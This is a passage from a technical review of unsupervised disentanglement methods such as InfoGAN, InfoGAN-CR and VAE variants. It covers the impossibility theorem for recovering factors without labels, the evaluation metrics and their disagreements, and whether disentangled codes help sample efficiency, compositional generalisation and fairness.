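Two features of the dSprites comparison favour InfoGAN. First, it had five codes, as many as there are factors, whereas the FactorVAE networks had ten and had to leave some unused. Zhu and colleagues point out that researchers usually supply more codes than factors. Their own InfoGAN averaged 0.65 on dSprites over ten runs, far below 0.82. Second, Lin and colleagues chose InfoGAN's settings by the scores they produced, which depend on the true factors, though they did the same for FactorVAE.

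Results also varied between runs. An early version of the InfoGAN-CR paper averaged 12 runs and reported 0.83 for the retuned InfoGAN and 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR. Because a few runs fail badly and do not recover, a later version repeated the experiment with 50 new runs, which gave the slightly lower values in the table. The 2016 paper showed one selected run out of five, so its readers could not have known about such failures.

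### The form of the auxiliary network

InfoGAN's performance also depends on the form of Q. In the version Lin and colleagues analyse, Q predicts each continuous code with a separate Gaussian of fixed width. They trained InfoGAN normally for 288,000 steps, then let Q also model dependences between the codes. The FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five codes, and training broke down. Predicting the codes separately therefore keeps training stable, but Lin and colleagues argue that it also gives InfoGAN an unintended bias towards some solutions.

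VAEs usually have a similar restriction because their encoders use a separate Gaussian for each code. Designers commonly chose this form to save computation, but according to *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, earlier researchers attribute VAEs' ability to disentangle to it. In InfoGAN, the restriction on Q cannot by itself align codes with factors, because if the generator mixed two codes by a rotation, Q could undo the rotation without increasing its total squared error.

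### Rewarding distinct changes

InfoGAN-CR adds a contrastive regulariser (CR) to InfoGAN, which rewards codes whose effects are easy to tell apart. The generator makes two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code but differ in the others. Another network, H, takes both images and predicts which code they share. H and the generator are both trained to make this prediction correct, which encourages the generator to give each code a recognisable effect.

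On dSprites, Lin and colleagues added this contrastive reward only for the last 34,560 of about 323,000 training steps, and it improved every score in the table. The information term was still needed. An earlier method that compared image pairs in a similar way, but had no information term, had a FactorVAE score of only 0.39. Adding the reward to the FactorVAE model did not noticeably change its score, and adding FactorVAE's independence penalty to InfoGAN-CR made it worse. Techniques that help one kind of model may therefore not help the other.

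In principle, the new reward has the same gap as the old one. If H could recover all the codes from each image, it could find the shared code by comparing their values, whether that code controls slant alone or a mixture of slant and thickness. The improvement must come from practical limits on H, which presumably detects a simple visible change more easily.

The benchmarks also omit difficult cases. The usual teapot images cover only some of the possible rotations. Preliminary experiments suggested that the leading methods fail when all three-dimensional rotations are included, which fits the earlier point that such rotations have no independent axes. The methods also failed to recover polar coordinates (distance and angle from a centre) in a modified version of dSprites.

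dSprites contains every combination of factors once, so it also doesn't test unequal categories, which caused trouble for uniform codes in *Elastic-InfoGAN*. In the earlier example, half of all digits are 1s and take up five of the ten code values. Under the one-to-one matching used in 2016, only one of those five could count as correct, and the remaining five values would have to cover the other nine digits. Even with an ideal generator, the code could then classify at most about 38% of the images correctly.

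### Simple changes in limited areas

Zhu and colleagues add assumptions about what people find interpretable, including that a code should affect a limited area of the image. For each code, their generator learns a mask made of soft-edged rectangles and applies the code's changes only inside it. A code for a fringe should affect the upper part of a face and leave the background unchanged.

The other assumption is that a code should produce a simple change. During training, one code is altered, and Q estimates all the codes of the images generated with and without the change. Both estimates of the altered code have to be accurate, but for every other code only the average of the two estimates has to match the true value. If an unaltered code is 0.5 in both images and Q estimates 0.3 and 0.7, it adds nothing to the loss, whereas equally large mistakes on the altered code would add 0.08. The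 generator therefore lowers the loss most by making changes along a single code easy to recognise.

These are the average FactorVAE scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | dSprites | 3DShapes |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 65.4 (7.0) | 83.7 (9.5) |
| FactorVAE | 82.2 (0.9) | 89 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 83.5 (6.9) | 92.0 (6.5) |

The average is slightly above FactorVAE's on both datasets, but runs vary so much that this is only weak evidence that the method is better. The dSprites result is for a network without masks, because adding them lowered the score to 81.5. Zhu and colleagues explain that the assumption of limited areas does not hold for these images. It is more plausible for faces, where the masks for hair covered the upper part of the image.

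For photographs, a pretrained vision network was used to measure how much the image changes as each code runs through its range, with smaller total changes counted as better. On FFHQ, a collection of high-resolution portraits, both additions together reduced this measure from 33.4 to 18.7 but raised a standard measure of image error from 11.0 to 13.5. On CelebA, the first measure fell from 10.9 to 8.1 with no loss of image quality. But the measure and the training method are both based on the assumption that interpretable changes are simple, so the improvement isn't independent evidence that the codes match human concepts.

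### Choosing a run without the answers

Supervised selection is of little use for data with unknown factors, where disentanglement is most needed. Lin and colleagues try to replace it with a method called ModelCentrality. They assume that good models resemble one another, while bad models fail in different ways. The method compares trained models in pairs, scoring one model as if the other's codes were the true factors. It then selects the model that agrees most with the rest on average.

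They applied it to 76 InfoGAN-CR models trained with different settings on dSprites. The selected model had a FactorVAE score of 0.92 and a mutual information gap of 0.45, compared with averages of 0.88 and 0.37 for the settings chosen with labels. Part of this gain is expected because they compare one selected model with an average over runs that include failures. The method also depends on the collection of models, because it would select a model that mixes factors if most of the models shared that mixture.

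The measure used by Zhu and colleagues can score each model separately. Its rank correlation with DCI disentanglement was 0.44 across 1,800 trained VAEs of six kinds. The main difficulty was models that ignore some factors, because they produce few changes and so look simple. The correlation rose to 0.72 among models with more than four active codes, but choosing that cutoff again requires some idea of how many factors there are.

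Disentanglement remains an open problem even on synthetic images. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) tests a VAE whose codes can take only a limited set of learned values. On Isaac3D, its codes controlled the factors more independently than those of FactorVAE, some of which still changed several factors at once. On the harder MPI3D images, both the new model and β-VAE had difficulty separating the factors.

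## Can factors of variation be recovered without labels?

Unlabelled images alone are not enough to recover the factors of variation behind them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that for any set of independent, continuous factors, there are other sets that mix all of them and would produce the same images with the same frequency. A method that receives only images cannot tell these sets apart. If it recovers the factors that people would name, something else must have made that possible, such as the form of the networks, a regularity in the data or a weaker kind of label.

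### The impossibility theorem

The theorem is about two or more independent factors z₁, …, z_d, whose joint probability density is a product, p(z) = Π p(z_i). It states that infinitely many invertible functions f turn each possible combination of factor values into another possible combination and have both of these properties:

- ∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u. A small change in any one of the old factors changes every new factor.
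- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

Let ẑ = f(z) be the new factors. A generator can convert ẑ back to z and then draw the image as before, which gives the same distribution of images P(x). Suppose a method finds a representation that separates the factors z perfectly. If ẑ had been the true factors, the images would have been the same, so the method would have found the same representation, but every feature in it would have been a mixture of the true factors.

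Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinitely many unlabelled images, whereas simple supervised methods approach the right answer as they get more labelled data. Researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover the separate sources of a mixed signal, had reached a similar result in 1999. The newer theorem adds an explicit way to construct the mixed factors. It covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones.

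### Two Gaussian factors turned by 45 degrees

Suppose that a digit's slant z₁ and thickness z₂ are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since a² + b² = z₁² + z₂², and a rotation leaves areas unchanged, the density of the new pair is (1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2). This density again factors into a function of a and a function of b, so a and b are also independent standard Gaussians.

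If the old generator draws the image G(z₁, z₂), where z₁ sets a digit's slant and z₂ its thickness, a new one with factors a and b can draw G((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Either generator is equally likely to produce any given image, so they fit any collection of images equally well. But a and b each mix slant and thickness. If a digit leans one unit further to the right while its thickness stays the same, a rises by 0.71 and b falls by 0.71.

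### From Gaussian to uniform codes

InfoGAN's continuous codes are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Turning them directly would not work. Pairs of such codes fill a square, and the turned pairs fill a diamond, in which a can reach its largest value only when b is zero. The turned codes would therefore depend on each other. The proof avoids this problem by converting the codes to Gaussians and back:

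1. Replace each code c by the probability of a smaller value, which is (c + 1)/2.
2. Replace this probability by the point on a standard Gaussian that has the same probability below it.
3. Turn the pair of Gaussian values by 45 degrees.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

| Slant and thickness codes | As Gaussian values | After the turn | New codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
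| (0.5, 0) | (0.67, 0) | (0.48, −0.48) | (0.37, −0.37) |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.67) | (0.48, 0.48) | (0.37, 0.37) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.95, 0) | (0.66, 0) |

The new codes are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, like the old ones, but changing only the slant changes both. Step 3 mixes the codes, while the other steps treat each code separately. The same steps work for any continuous distribution. For more than two factors, the proof replaces the rotation with multiplication by the matrix A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 chosen so that no entry of A is zero. Different choices of v give the infinite family of functions in the theorem.

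### The same argument for InfoGAN

Chen and colleagues hoped to recover a digit's identity, angle and thickness "by simply specifying" that three independent variables, one ten-way and two continuous, generate each image. The theorem from Locatello and colleagues implies that this specification is not enough. They state it for generative models in general, so applying it to InfoGAN is an inference, though a straightforward one.

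Suppose a generator G(z, c) has codes c that control slant and thickness separately. An invertible function f can mix these codes into c′ = f(c), and a second generator, G′(z, c′) = G(z, f⁻¹(c′)), can read the mixed codes. Both generators produce the same distribution of images, so the discriminator's part of the objective is the same. The mutual information is also the same, because f is invertible and c′ can be worked out from an image whenever c can. InfoGAN's objective, V(D, G) − λI(c; G(z, c)), therefore has the same value for both generators. Lin and colleagues similarly note that a fully entangled code can reach infinite mutual information. They attribute InfoGAN's reasonable results to implementation choices that alter its objective.

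With the ten-way code, a generator could also mix slant and thickness by a different angle for each digit, and the codes would still be independent. InfoGAN's chairs may be a mild case of this, since one value of the rotation code could correspond to different angles for different types of chair.

### What could still break the tie

In practice, InfoGAN maximises a lower bound on the mutual information, and this bound can differ between the two generators. Its auxiliary network Q usually predicts each continuous code with a separate Gaussian, so it cannot represent correlated errors. Suppose the slant code can be inferred from the images with a typical error of 0.1 and the thickness code with a typical error of 0.4, and the errors are independent. Q can represent these errors exactly. If the generator uses the turned codes a and b instead, both have a typical error of 0.29, and their errors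 have a correlation of 0.88 because both come mostly from the thickness. Q's inability to represent this correlation lowers the bound by about 0.75 nats, although the mutual information is unchanged. Training would then favour the separate codes.

By the same calculation, the preference disappears if both codes can be recovered from the images with an error of 0.2, because the errors of a and b are then uncorrelated and Q does equally well with either pair. It also disappears if the width of Q's Gaussians is fixed, as in the released MNIST program, because rotating the codes leaves the total squared error unchanged. The form of Q can therefore favor one pair only if Q estimates its own widths and the factors can be recovered from the images with unequal precision.

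Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, give a general formula behind this effect. For two codes it reads

I(z₁, z₂; x) − I(z₁; x) − I(z₂; x) = C(z|x) − C(z),

where C(z) measures the dependence between the codes over the whole dataset and C(z|x) measures the average dependence that remains once the image is known. Yang and colleagues propose that in a disentangled representation each code shares the same amount of information with the image whatever the values of the other codes, which makes the left side zero. When the codes are independent overall, they must then also be independent given the image. In the example, the mixed codes fail this condition by 0.75 nats. It is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one, as the case of equal errors illustrates.

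Yang and colleagues tested the idea by giving VAEs correlated noise instead of independent noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between every two codes. They trained three kinds of VAE ten times each on three datasets, and the mutual information gap fell in every case. On dSprites, the reconstruction error hardly changed for two of the three kinds. They also trained InfoGAN on MNIST with two continuous codes and judged the results only by eye. With the usual Q, one code controlled rotation and the other controlled width. With a correlated Q, neither code had a recognisable meaning, and changing them often changed the digit.

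The experiment reverses the preference for separate codes rather than removing it. A Q that always assumes a correlation of 0.9 fits the mixed codes in the example almost perfectly, but it would lose about 0.83 nats on the separate ones. The results confirm that the form of the noise affects which codes a network learns. Testing whether networks would mix the codes without pressure either way would require letting Q learn the correlation from the data. Lin and colleagues did something similar by letting Q model dependences, but training broke down, so the resulting low score is hard to interpret.

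A preference for simple functions may also favour separate codes, although this is a conjecture. It would help little with Gaussian codes, because the generator's first layer can absorb a rotation of the codes in its weights, leaving the other layers unchanged. With uniform codes, the mixing function is nonlinear. A small change in the slant code moves each mixed code by 0.71 times as much near the centre of the range, but by 2.7 times as much at a slant of 0.98. A generator that takes the mixed codes as input has to undo this distortion, so networks should tend to favour separate codes if they learn gently varying functions more easily.

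### A test with 12,600 models

The theorem doesn't settle whether existing methods happen to find the right solution. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE. They trained each method on seven datasets, with six strengths for its extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each strength, which made 12,600 models. The seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. All the models had the same architecture and ten codes. The journal version added an eighth dataset, photographs of a robotic arm, which brought the total to 14,400.

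All six methods are VAEs, so the study contains no direct evidence about InfoGAN or any other GAN. The theorem still applies to InfoGAN, but the percentages below do not. Lin and colleagues' failed runs suggest that InfoGAN's results also depend on the seed, though their experiments do not separate the seed's effect from the others as this study does.

For each dataset and disentanglement score, Locatello and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the score between models the method explained, and how much the method and the penalty strength explained together. They attribute the rest to the random seed. The table gives the average and some individual cases, with the seed's share calculated by subtraction.

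| Score and dataset | Method | Method and strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all | 37% | 59% | 41% |
| Mutual information gap, SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |
| Mutual information gap, dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| FactorVAE score, Cars3D | 26% | 42% | 58% |
| Mutual information gap, dSprites with a noisy background | 11% | 29% | 71% |

On average, the choice of method accounts for 37% of the variation, and the penalty strength adds only 22 percentage points. Seeds and settings together account for the other 63%, so the usual summary of this result, that they matter more than the method, is true of the two combined. These shares differ greatly between datasets. On SmallNORB, the choice of method mattered most by far. On Cars3D, a good run with a poor setting often beat a poor run with a good setting. No method was consistently the best across datasets and scores.

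The methods did not even achieve the independence most of them aim for. The penalties mostly act on codes sampled from the encoder's Gaussians, but users normally take the Gaussians' means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the sampled codes less dependent on one another, but for β-VAE and one of its variants they made the means more dependent, possibly because a strong penalty leaves some codes mostly noise, which hides any relation between their means.

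Most of the study's limits were deliberate. Locatello and colleagues fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. They did not vary the architecture, the optimiser or the number of codes. Nearly all the images were synthetic and varied in few factors, with every combination of those factors equally common.

### Picking a good model without labels

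Large differences between runs would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried to do this using measures such as reconstruction error and the dependence between codes. The correlations between these measures and the disentanglement scores followed no clear pattern across datasets.

They then tested whether good settings carry over from a labelled dataset to an unlabelled one. They chose the best method and penalty strength by one score on one dataset and compared a new run with a randomly chosen model. In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues report how often the chosen settings did at least as well:

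| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Only using the same score and dataset gives a result far above a coin toss, and this requires labels for that dataset. Settings transferred well between dSprites and a version with coloured shapes, but the two are nearly the same. Even with perfectly chosen settings, researchers would not know which seeds to keep. Locatello and colleagues object to papers that present one setting and one seed with a high score, because such a result shows that a good model exists but not how to find it. The selected runs in the 2016 InfoGAN paper are open to the same objection.

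Lin and colleagues are more optimistic, because their ModelCentrality method selects models by their agreement with one another. On computer-generated images of teapots, the InfoGAN-CR model it selected had a FactorVAE score of 1.00 and a mutual information gap of 0.53. The best averages for settings chosen with labels were 0.82 and 0.38. Lin and colleagues also compared ModelCentrality with UDR, an earlier method that measures agreement by predicting one model's codes from another's, for example with a linear rule. For 76 InfoGAN-CR models on dSprites, UDR's ranking was almost unrelated to the disentanglement scores, while ModelCentrality's followed them closely. Among FactorVAE models, ModelCentrality's choices did slightly better on most scores than those of the better version of UDR. Their FactorVAE score was 0.84 against 0.81, but their mutual information gap was lower, at 0.37 against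 0.40.

This success is consistent with the theorem. Networks with the same architecture and loss are biased toward the same solution among equivalent ones, so their agreement can reveal that bias. But only labels or human inspection can show whether the factors in that solution are slant and thickness or two mixtures of them.

### How far the scores agree

The comparison of methods depends on which score is used, because the scores do not always rank models in the same order. Locatello and colleagues found strong correlations between all the scores except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity on dSprites and most of its variants. The correlations were mild on the other datasets. In the journal version, a seventh score, based on how far a code moves when other factors change, also agreed poorly with the rest.

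Two models trained on simple 3D scenes show how disentanglement metrics can disagree. The models look about equally disentangled when one varies their codes, though the second is arguably better because one of the first model's codes slightly changes the object's shape when it should not. Yet the first model's mutual information gap is twice as large (0.66 versus 0.33), while the second scores higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

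Locatello and colleagues traced such conflicts to the two steps in calculating a score. The first step produces a table of estimates of how strongly each code relates to each factor, and the second condenses the table into one number. When they condensed the same table in different ways, the mutual information gap agreed closely with DCI completeness and less well with DCI disentanglement, which supports the earlier distinction between compactness and modularity. The rankings of the same models also often differed depending on whether the table was estimated with decision trees, mutual information or a linear classifier.

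Having too few labelled examples is another source of error. With 10,000 examples, repeated measurements ranked the models in nearly the same order, but with 100 the rankings were much less stable. Locatello and colleagues recommend condensing the tables the DCI way, ideally using tables from both decision trees and mutual information.

### What extra information can settle

The theorem shows only that recovery is impossible without assumptions. Locatello and colleagues emphasise that real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. To recover the factors, the method must select one of the equivalent solutions, and that solution must match the factors that produced the data.

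Some proofs of identifiability use an additional observed variable u, such as a picture's timestamp. As Yang and colleagues report, Khemakhem, Kingma and Hyvärinen proved such a result in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, which introduced iVAE (identifiable VAE). Their proof assumes that the factors are independent for each value of u.

For example, suppose that u is the identity of the writer, and that two writers contribute equally many digits. Writer A's digits vary a lot in slant (variance 1) and little in thickness (variance 0.25), while writer B's do the reverse. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the mixed codes a and b have a covariance of −0.375 for writer A and 0.375 for writer B. These values cancel out over all the digits, so the codes appear uncorrelated even though they are dependent within each writer's digits. A method that requires independence for each writer can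 therefore reject this mixture, using a record of who wrote each digit but no labels for slant or thickness. This works only if u affects the factors differently. If each writer's two variances were equal, and writer B varied twice as much as writer A in both respects, the rotated codes would remain independent for both writers.

Pairs of images can also help to separate factors. If two images show the same digit with only its slant changed, a code that stores slant and thickness separately will differ in one number, while a code that mixes them will differ in two. Training a network to explain each pair with as few changed numbers as possible therefore favors the separate code. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea, using pairs that share some of their factors without telling the network which ones. Pairs in which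 slant and thickness always change together would not help to separate them.

Earlier designs relied on such information. The transforming autoencoder, the first capsule network, learned positions from pairs of images with a known shift between them. Chen and colleagues objected that such methods need a grouping of the data "that is generally not available", though they also mention a method that gets the grouping from consecutive video frames. Lin and colleagues suggest that InfoGAN-CR could also learn from pairs, such as photographs of a person with and without glasses, because it already trains on pairs of generated images that share one code.

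### Restrictions on the generator

Restricting how the factors may produce the image can also break the tie, without additional data. In linear ICA, each measured quantity is a weighted sum of the sources. Comon proved in 1994 that the sources are then identifiable if they are independent and not Gaussian. As the square and the diamond illustrate, rotating two uniform codes makes them dependent unless the rotation only swaps or reverses the axes. Two Gaussian codes form a round cloud with no preferred axes, so the method cannot separate them.

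Images are not weighted sums of slant and thickness, but the weaker assumption that the generator preserves small distances has a similar effect. Under this assumption, equal small steps in the codes always change the image by equal amounts. Two sets of codes that both satisfy it can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. This rules out the bending function for uniform codes, which preserves the length of small steps at the centre but not near the edge. That leaves the linear problem, which can be solved if the factors are non-Gaussian. *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proved that these two assumptions together are sufficient.

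It is less certain how often real images satisfy the assumption about distances. Even dSprites violates it if distance is measured by the number of changed pixels. Moving a large square one step to the right changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the effect of the position code depends on the size code, and rescaling each code separately cannot correct this. A different measure of distance might work better, but the designer would then have to supply that measure too.

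### When the factors are correlated

Most of these methods assume that the true factors are independent, which is often false. Suppose that thick digits tend to lean to the right, so that slant and thickness, both standard Gaussians, have a correlation of 0.5. The rotated factors a and b then have variances of 1.5 and 0.5 and a correlation of zero, which makes them independent because they are jointly Gaussian. In the uncorrelated case, a penalty on dependence between codes was the same for both solutions. Here it is lower for a and b, so a method that uses it will favour these mixtures over the true factors, slant and thickness.

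The large study could not reveal this problem because its datasets contain all combinations of factors equally often. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained models on images with correlated factors and found that the codes reflected the correlations. InfoGAN has the same problem because it draws its codes independently.

Training on pairs of images is more robust to correlated factors. If only the slant changes in some pairs, the mixed codes a and b both change within each of those pairs, however strongly slant and thickness are correlated across the dataset. Träuble and colleagues found that such weak supervision during training could remove the correlations from the codes, and that a few labels could also correct a model after training.

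## Do disentangled features generalise, transfer or make networks fairer?

Disentangled features should be useful as well as interpretable. If one code holds a digit's slant and another its thickness, a classifier for slant needs only the first. It should learn from fewer examples, handle unfamiliar combinations of slant and thickness, and ignore properties that shouldn't affect its answer. Researchers have tested these expectations mainly on VAEs, so the results apply only indirectly to InfoGAN and capsules. They found faster learning on one demanding task and somewhat fairer predictions under favourable assumptions, but little help with new combinations of factors.

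### Learning from fewer examples

In their study of 12,600 VAEs, Locatello and colleagues chose the simplest possible task. A classifier received an image's codes and had to give the value of each factor, such as the object's shape or position. They measured efficiency as

efficiency = (accuracy with 100 labelled examples) / (accuracy with 10,000 labelled examples).

More disentangled models were not reliably more efficient, where efficiency is accuracy with few training examples divided by accuracy with many. Accuracy did rise with most disentanglement scores on dSprites and its variants, but higher accuracy does not always mean higher efficiency. A classifier that reaches 60% accuracy with few examples and 90% with many has an efficiency of 0.67, while one that reaches only 40% and 50% has an efficiency of 0.80. Locatello and colleagues hesitated to credit the higher accuracy to disentanglement,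 because some of the scores partly measure how much information the codes contain.

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a harder task and found a clearer benefit. Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a type of IQ test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses from six candidates to fill the gap. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row. For example, all the objects in a row might share a colour and a size. The solver has to use the complete rows to work out which factors stay constant, then pick the candidate that keeps them constant in the last row.

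"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" trained 360 VAEs and used their codes as input for 3,600 reasoning networks. During the first 20,000 training steps, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on visual reasoning puzzles, DCI disentanglement slightly less and the mutual information gap only weakly. After 100,000 steps, none of the scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the VAE's reconstruction error predicted it better. With enough training, a network can apparently learn to use codes that mix several factors, but it cannot recover information that the codes lack.

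To solve a puzzle, a network must detect that two pictures share the value of one factor while others vary. Identifying a factor's value in a single image requires no such comparison. If two digits have the same thickness t but different slants s, their separate codes (s, t) have one number in common, while their mixed codes (s + t, s − t) have none.

The two studies also used different measures. The puzzle study compared accuracies directly, so a representation that was better at every stage counted as an advantage. "Few" examples also meant something different there, since each step used 32 new puzzles and 20,000 steps therefore used 640,000. The results are compatible, and the studies share two authors, Locatello and Bachem. In the journal version of the larger study, Locatello and colleagues conclude only that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

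A correlation between models cannot prove that disentanglement caused the faster learning. But reconstruction error was a much weaker predictor early in training, so the amount of information in the codes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the puzzle experiment on 3DShapes, a set of simple coloured scenes, with VAEs trained on pairs of images, and it too found a benefit only when the reasoning network had seen relatively few puzzles.

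### New combinations of familiar factors

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned how factors combine should be able to recombine their familiar values in new ways. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that a VAE did this, reconstructing digits such as thick 7s or narrow 0s after training without them. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) that the experiment did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled VAE might have done just as well.

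Montero and colleagues compared ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs whose disentanglement scores varied widely. They trained the models on dSprites with some images removed, then tested how well the models reconstructed those images.

| Test | Images missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | Ellipses of certain sizes and angles near the bottom right corner, one of 243 groups | Models mostly succeeded |
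| A whole range | All squares in the right half | All models failed |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | All models failed |

The narrow gap removes roughly 3,000 images, and very similar ones remain in the training set. The missing squares make up a sixth of the dataset, or 122,880 images.

The failure was clearest with squares, which appeared only on the left in the training images, while the other shapes appeared on both sides. The training images therefore included every shape and every position, but no squares on the right. When the models had to redraw a square on the right, the entangled ones tended to produce a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled models also made mistakes, but they drew a recognisable shape in the correct place, the one most similar to a square among those that had appeared there in training.

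Imperfect disentanglement was not the cause. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder on the true factor values, which are perfectly disentangled by definition. Its reconstruction error was lower, but it could not draw the missing squares either. A simplified case with two shapes and two positions shows why separate codes are not enough:

| Shape code | Position code | In training? | Decoder A draws | Decoder B draws |
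|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | Left | Yes | Ellipse, left | Ellipse, left |
| Ellipse | Right | Yes | Ellipse, right | Ellipse, right |
| Square | Left | Yes | Square, left | Square, left |
| Square | Right | No | Square, right | Ellipse, right |

Decoder A always draws the shape specified by the shape code, while decoder B draws a square only if the position code also specifies "left". Both fit the training images perfectly, so only the network's inductive bias can favour A, and the results suggest that these networks behave more like B. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalise by overall similarity to the training images. They suggest that disentanglement may be necessary for recombining factors but not sufficient, because the network also needs a mechanism that combines the codes without interference.

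The same pattern appeared on 3DShapes, and again with a task that requires recombination. The network receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape of the second. Training on this task produced highly disentangled codes without any extra penalty, but the reconstruction loss still rose from 50 on the training images to 346 when a whole range of combinations was missing from training.

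Montero and colleagues ran only three seeds per setting and reported the most disentangled runs, so they could have missed a modest relation between disentanglement and generalisation. The decoder also failed when given the true factors, which is stronger evidence against such a relation because no encoder could supply better codes.

### Recognising new combinations

Drawing an unfamiliar combination may be harder than recognising one. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested recognition with more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds. Some were ordinary networks trained to predict the factors directly from images. Others used disentanglement methods, including β-VAE and three methods trained on pairs of images, and a small network then predicted the factors from the finished codes.

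In the composition test, a network might see small objects everywhere and large ones only on the left, then have to recognise large objects on the right. Schott and colleagues scored each factor by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. Performance dropped sharply on MPI3D, photographs of objects attached to a robotic arm. A computer-generated version of the same scenes gave similar results, so photographic detail was not to blame. The networks did much better on 3DShapes, perhaps because the floor, walls and object always appear in the same places, which lets a network read each colour from a fixed spot.

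The disentanglement methods did worse overall than the ordinary networks. Among them, however, DCI disentanglement scores had a correlation of 0.63 with performance, whereas Montero and colleagues had found no relation. This may be partly because Schott and colleagues included the codes of the test images when calculating the score, so an encoder that confuses factors in unfamiliar images would score lower on both disentanglement and performance. The correlation also varied between tests and was not statistically significant for new combinations on 3DShapes.

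Schott and colleagues then gave the small prediction network the true factors instead of learned codes, and it scored above 0.99 on every test, including those with unfamiliar values. A high score was expected, since the network only had to copy its input, but it shows that the fault lies in the encoder, which no longer produces the right codes for unfamiliar images. A code can therefore look disentangled on familiar images and still fail on new ones. Drawing images remains hard even with the true factors.

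*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar failure with several hundred VAEs. Classifiers trained to identify an object's shape and size from the VAEs' codes often did no better than guessing on combinations of shape and size that were missing from their training images. A linear classifier did worse, so according to the paper, the larger classifier probably didn't fail merely because it had learned a false association between shape and size. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they used different datasets and left out different combinations.

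### Values outside the training range

Transfer to new conditions often involves values that a network has never seen, such as a larger object or a new colour. Separate codes help less here, because there is no familiar value to recombine. Schott and colleagues found that networks pulled nearly all their predictions for unseen values towards the training average. For example, a network might train on horizontal positions from 0 to 24, with an average of 12. If it then predicts 21 for an object at position 30, it has covered only half the distance from the average to the true value.

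When only one factor had an unfamiliar value, the networks still predicted the other factors fairly well. Disentanglement is expected to provide this benefit, among others, but ordinary networks had it too. Extra training data may be a more practical way to improve transfer. On MPI3D, networks pretrained on the large ImageNet collection did better on average than the same networks without pretraining.

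A doctoral thesis, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), reports less encouraging results for the other factors. Encoders given unfamiliar images sometimes misjudged even the factors whose values were familiar, apparently regardless of how disentangled their codes were. In one example, a VAE's codes were perfectly disentangled on the training data, but it still redrew objects only in colours it had seen in training.

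### Fairer predictions

A prediction can be unfair if it depends on a sensitive property, such as a person's gender, that should have no influence on it. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, asked whether disentanglement reduces this dependence when nobody has recorded the sensitive property. They used a criterion called demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each answer equally often in every group. Their measure of its violation is

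unfairness = (1/|S|) Σ_s TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ|s)),

where ŷ is the prediction, s runs over the |S| values of the sensitive factor, and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that thickness is the target, slant is the sensitive factor, and half the digits lean each way. If a classifier calls 60% of right-leaning digits thick and 40% of left-leaning ones, the overall share is 50%. Each group differs from it by 10 percentage points, so the unfairness is 0.10.

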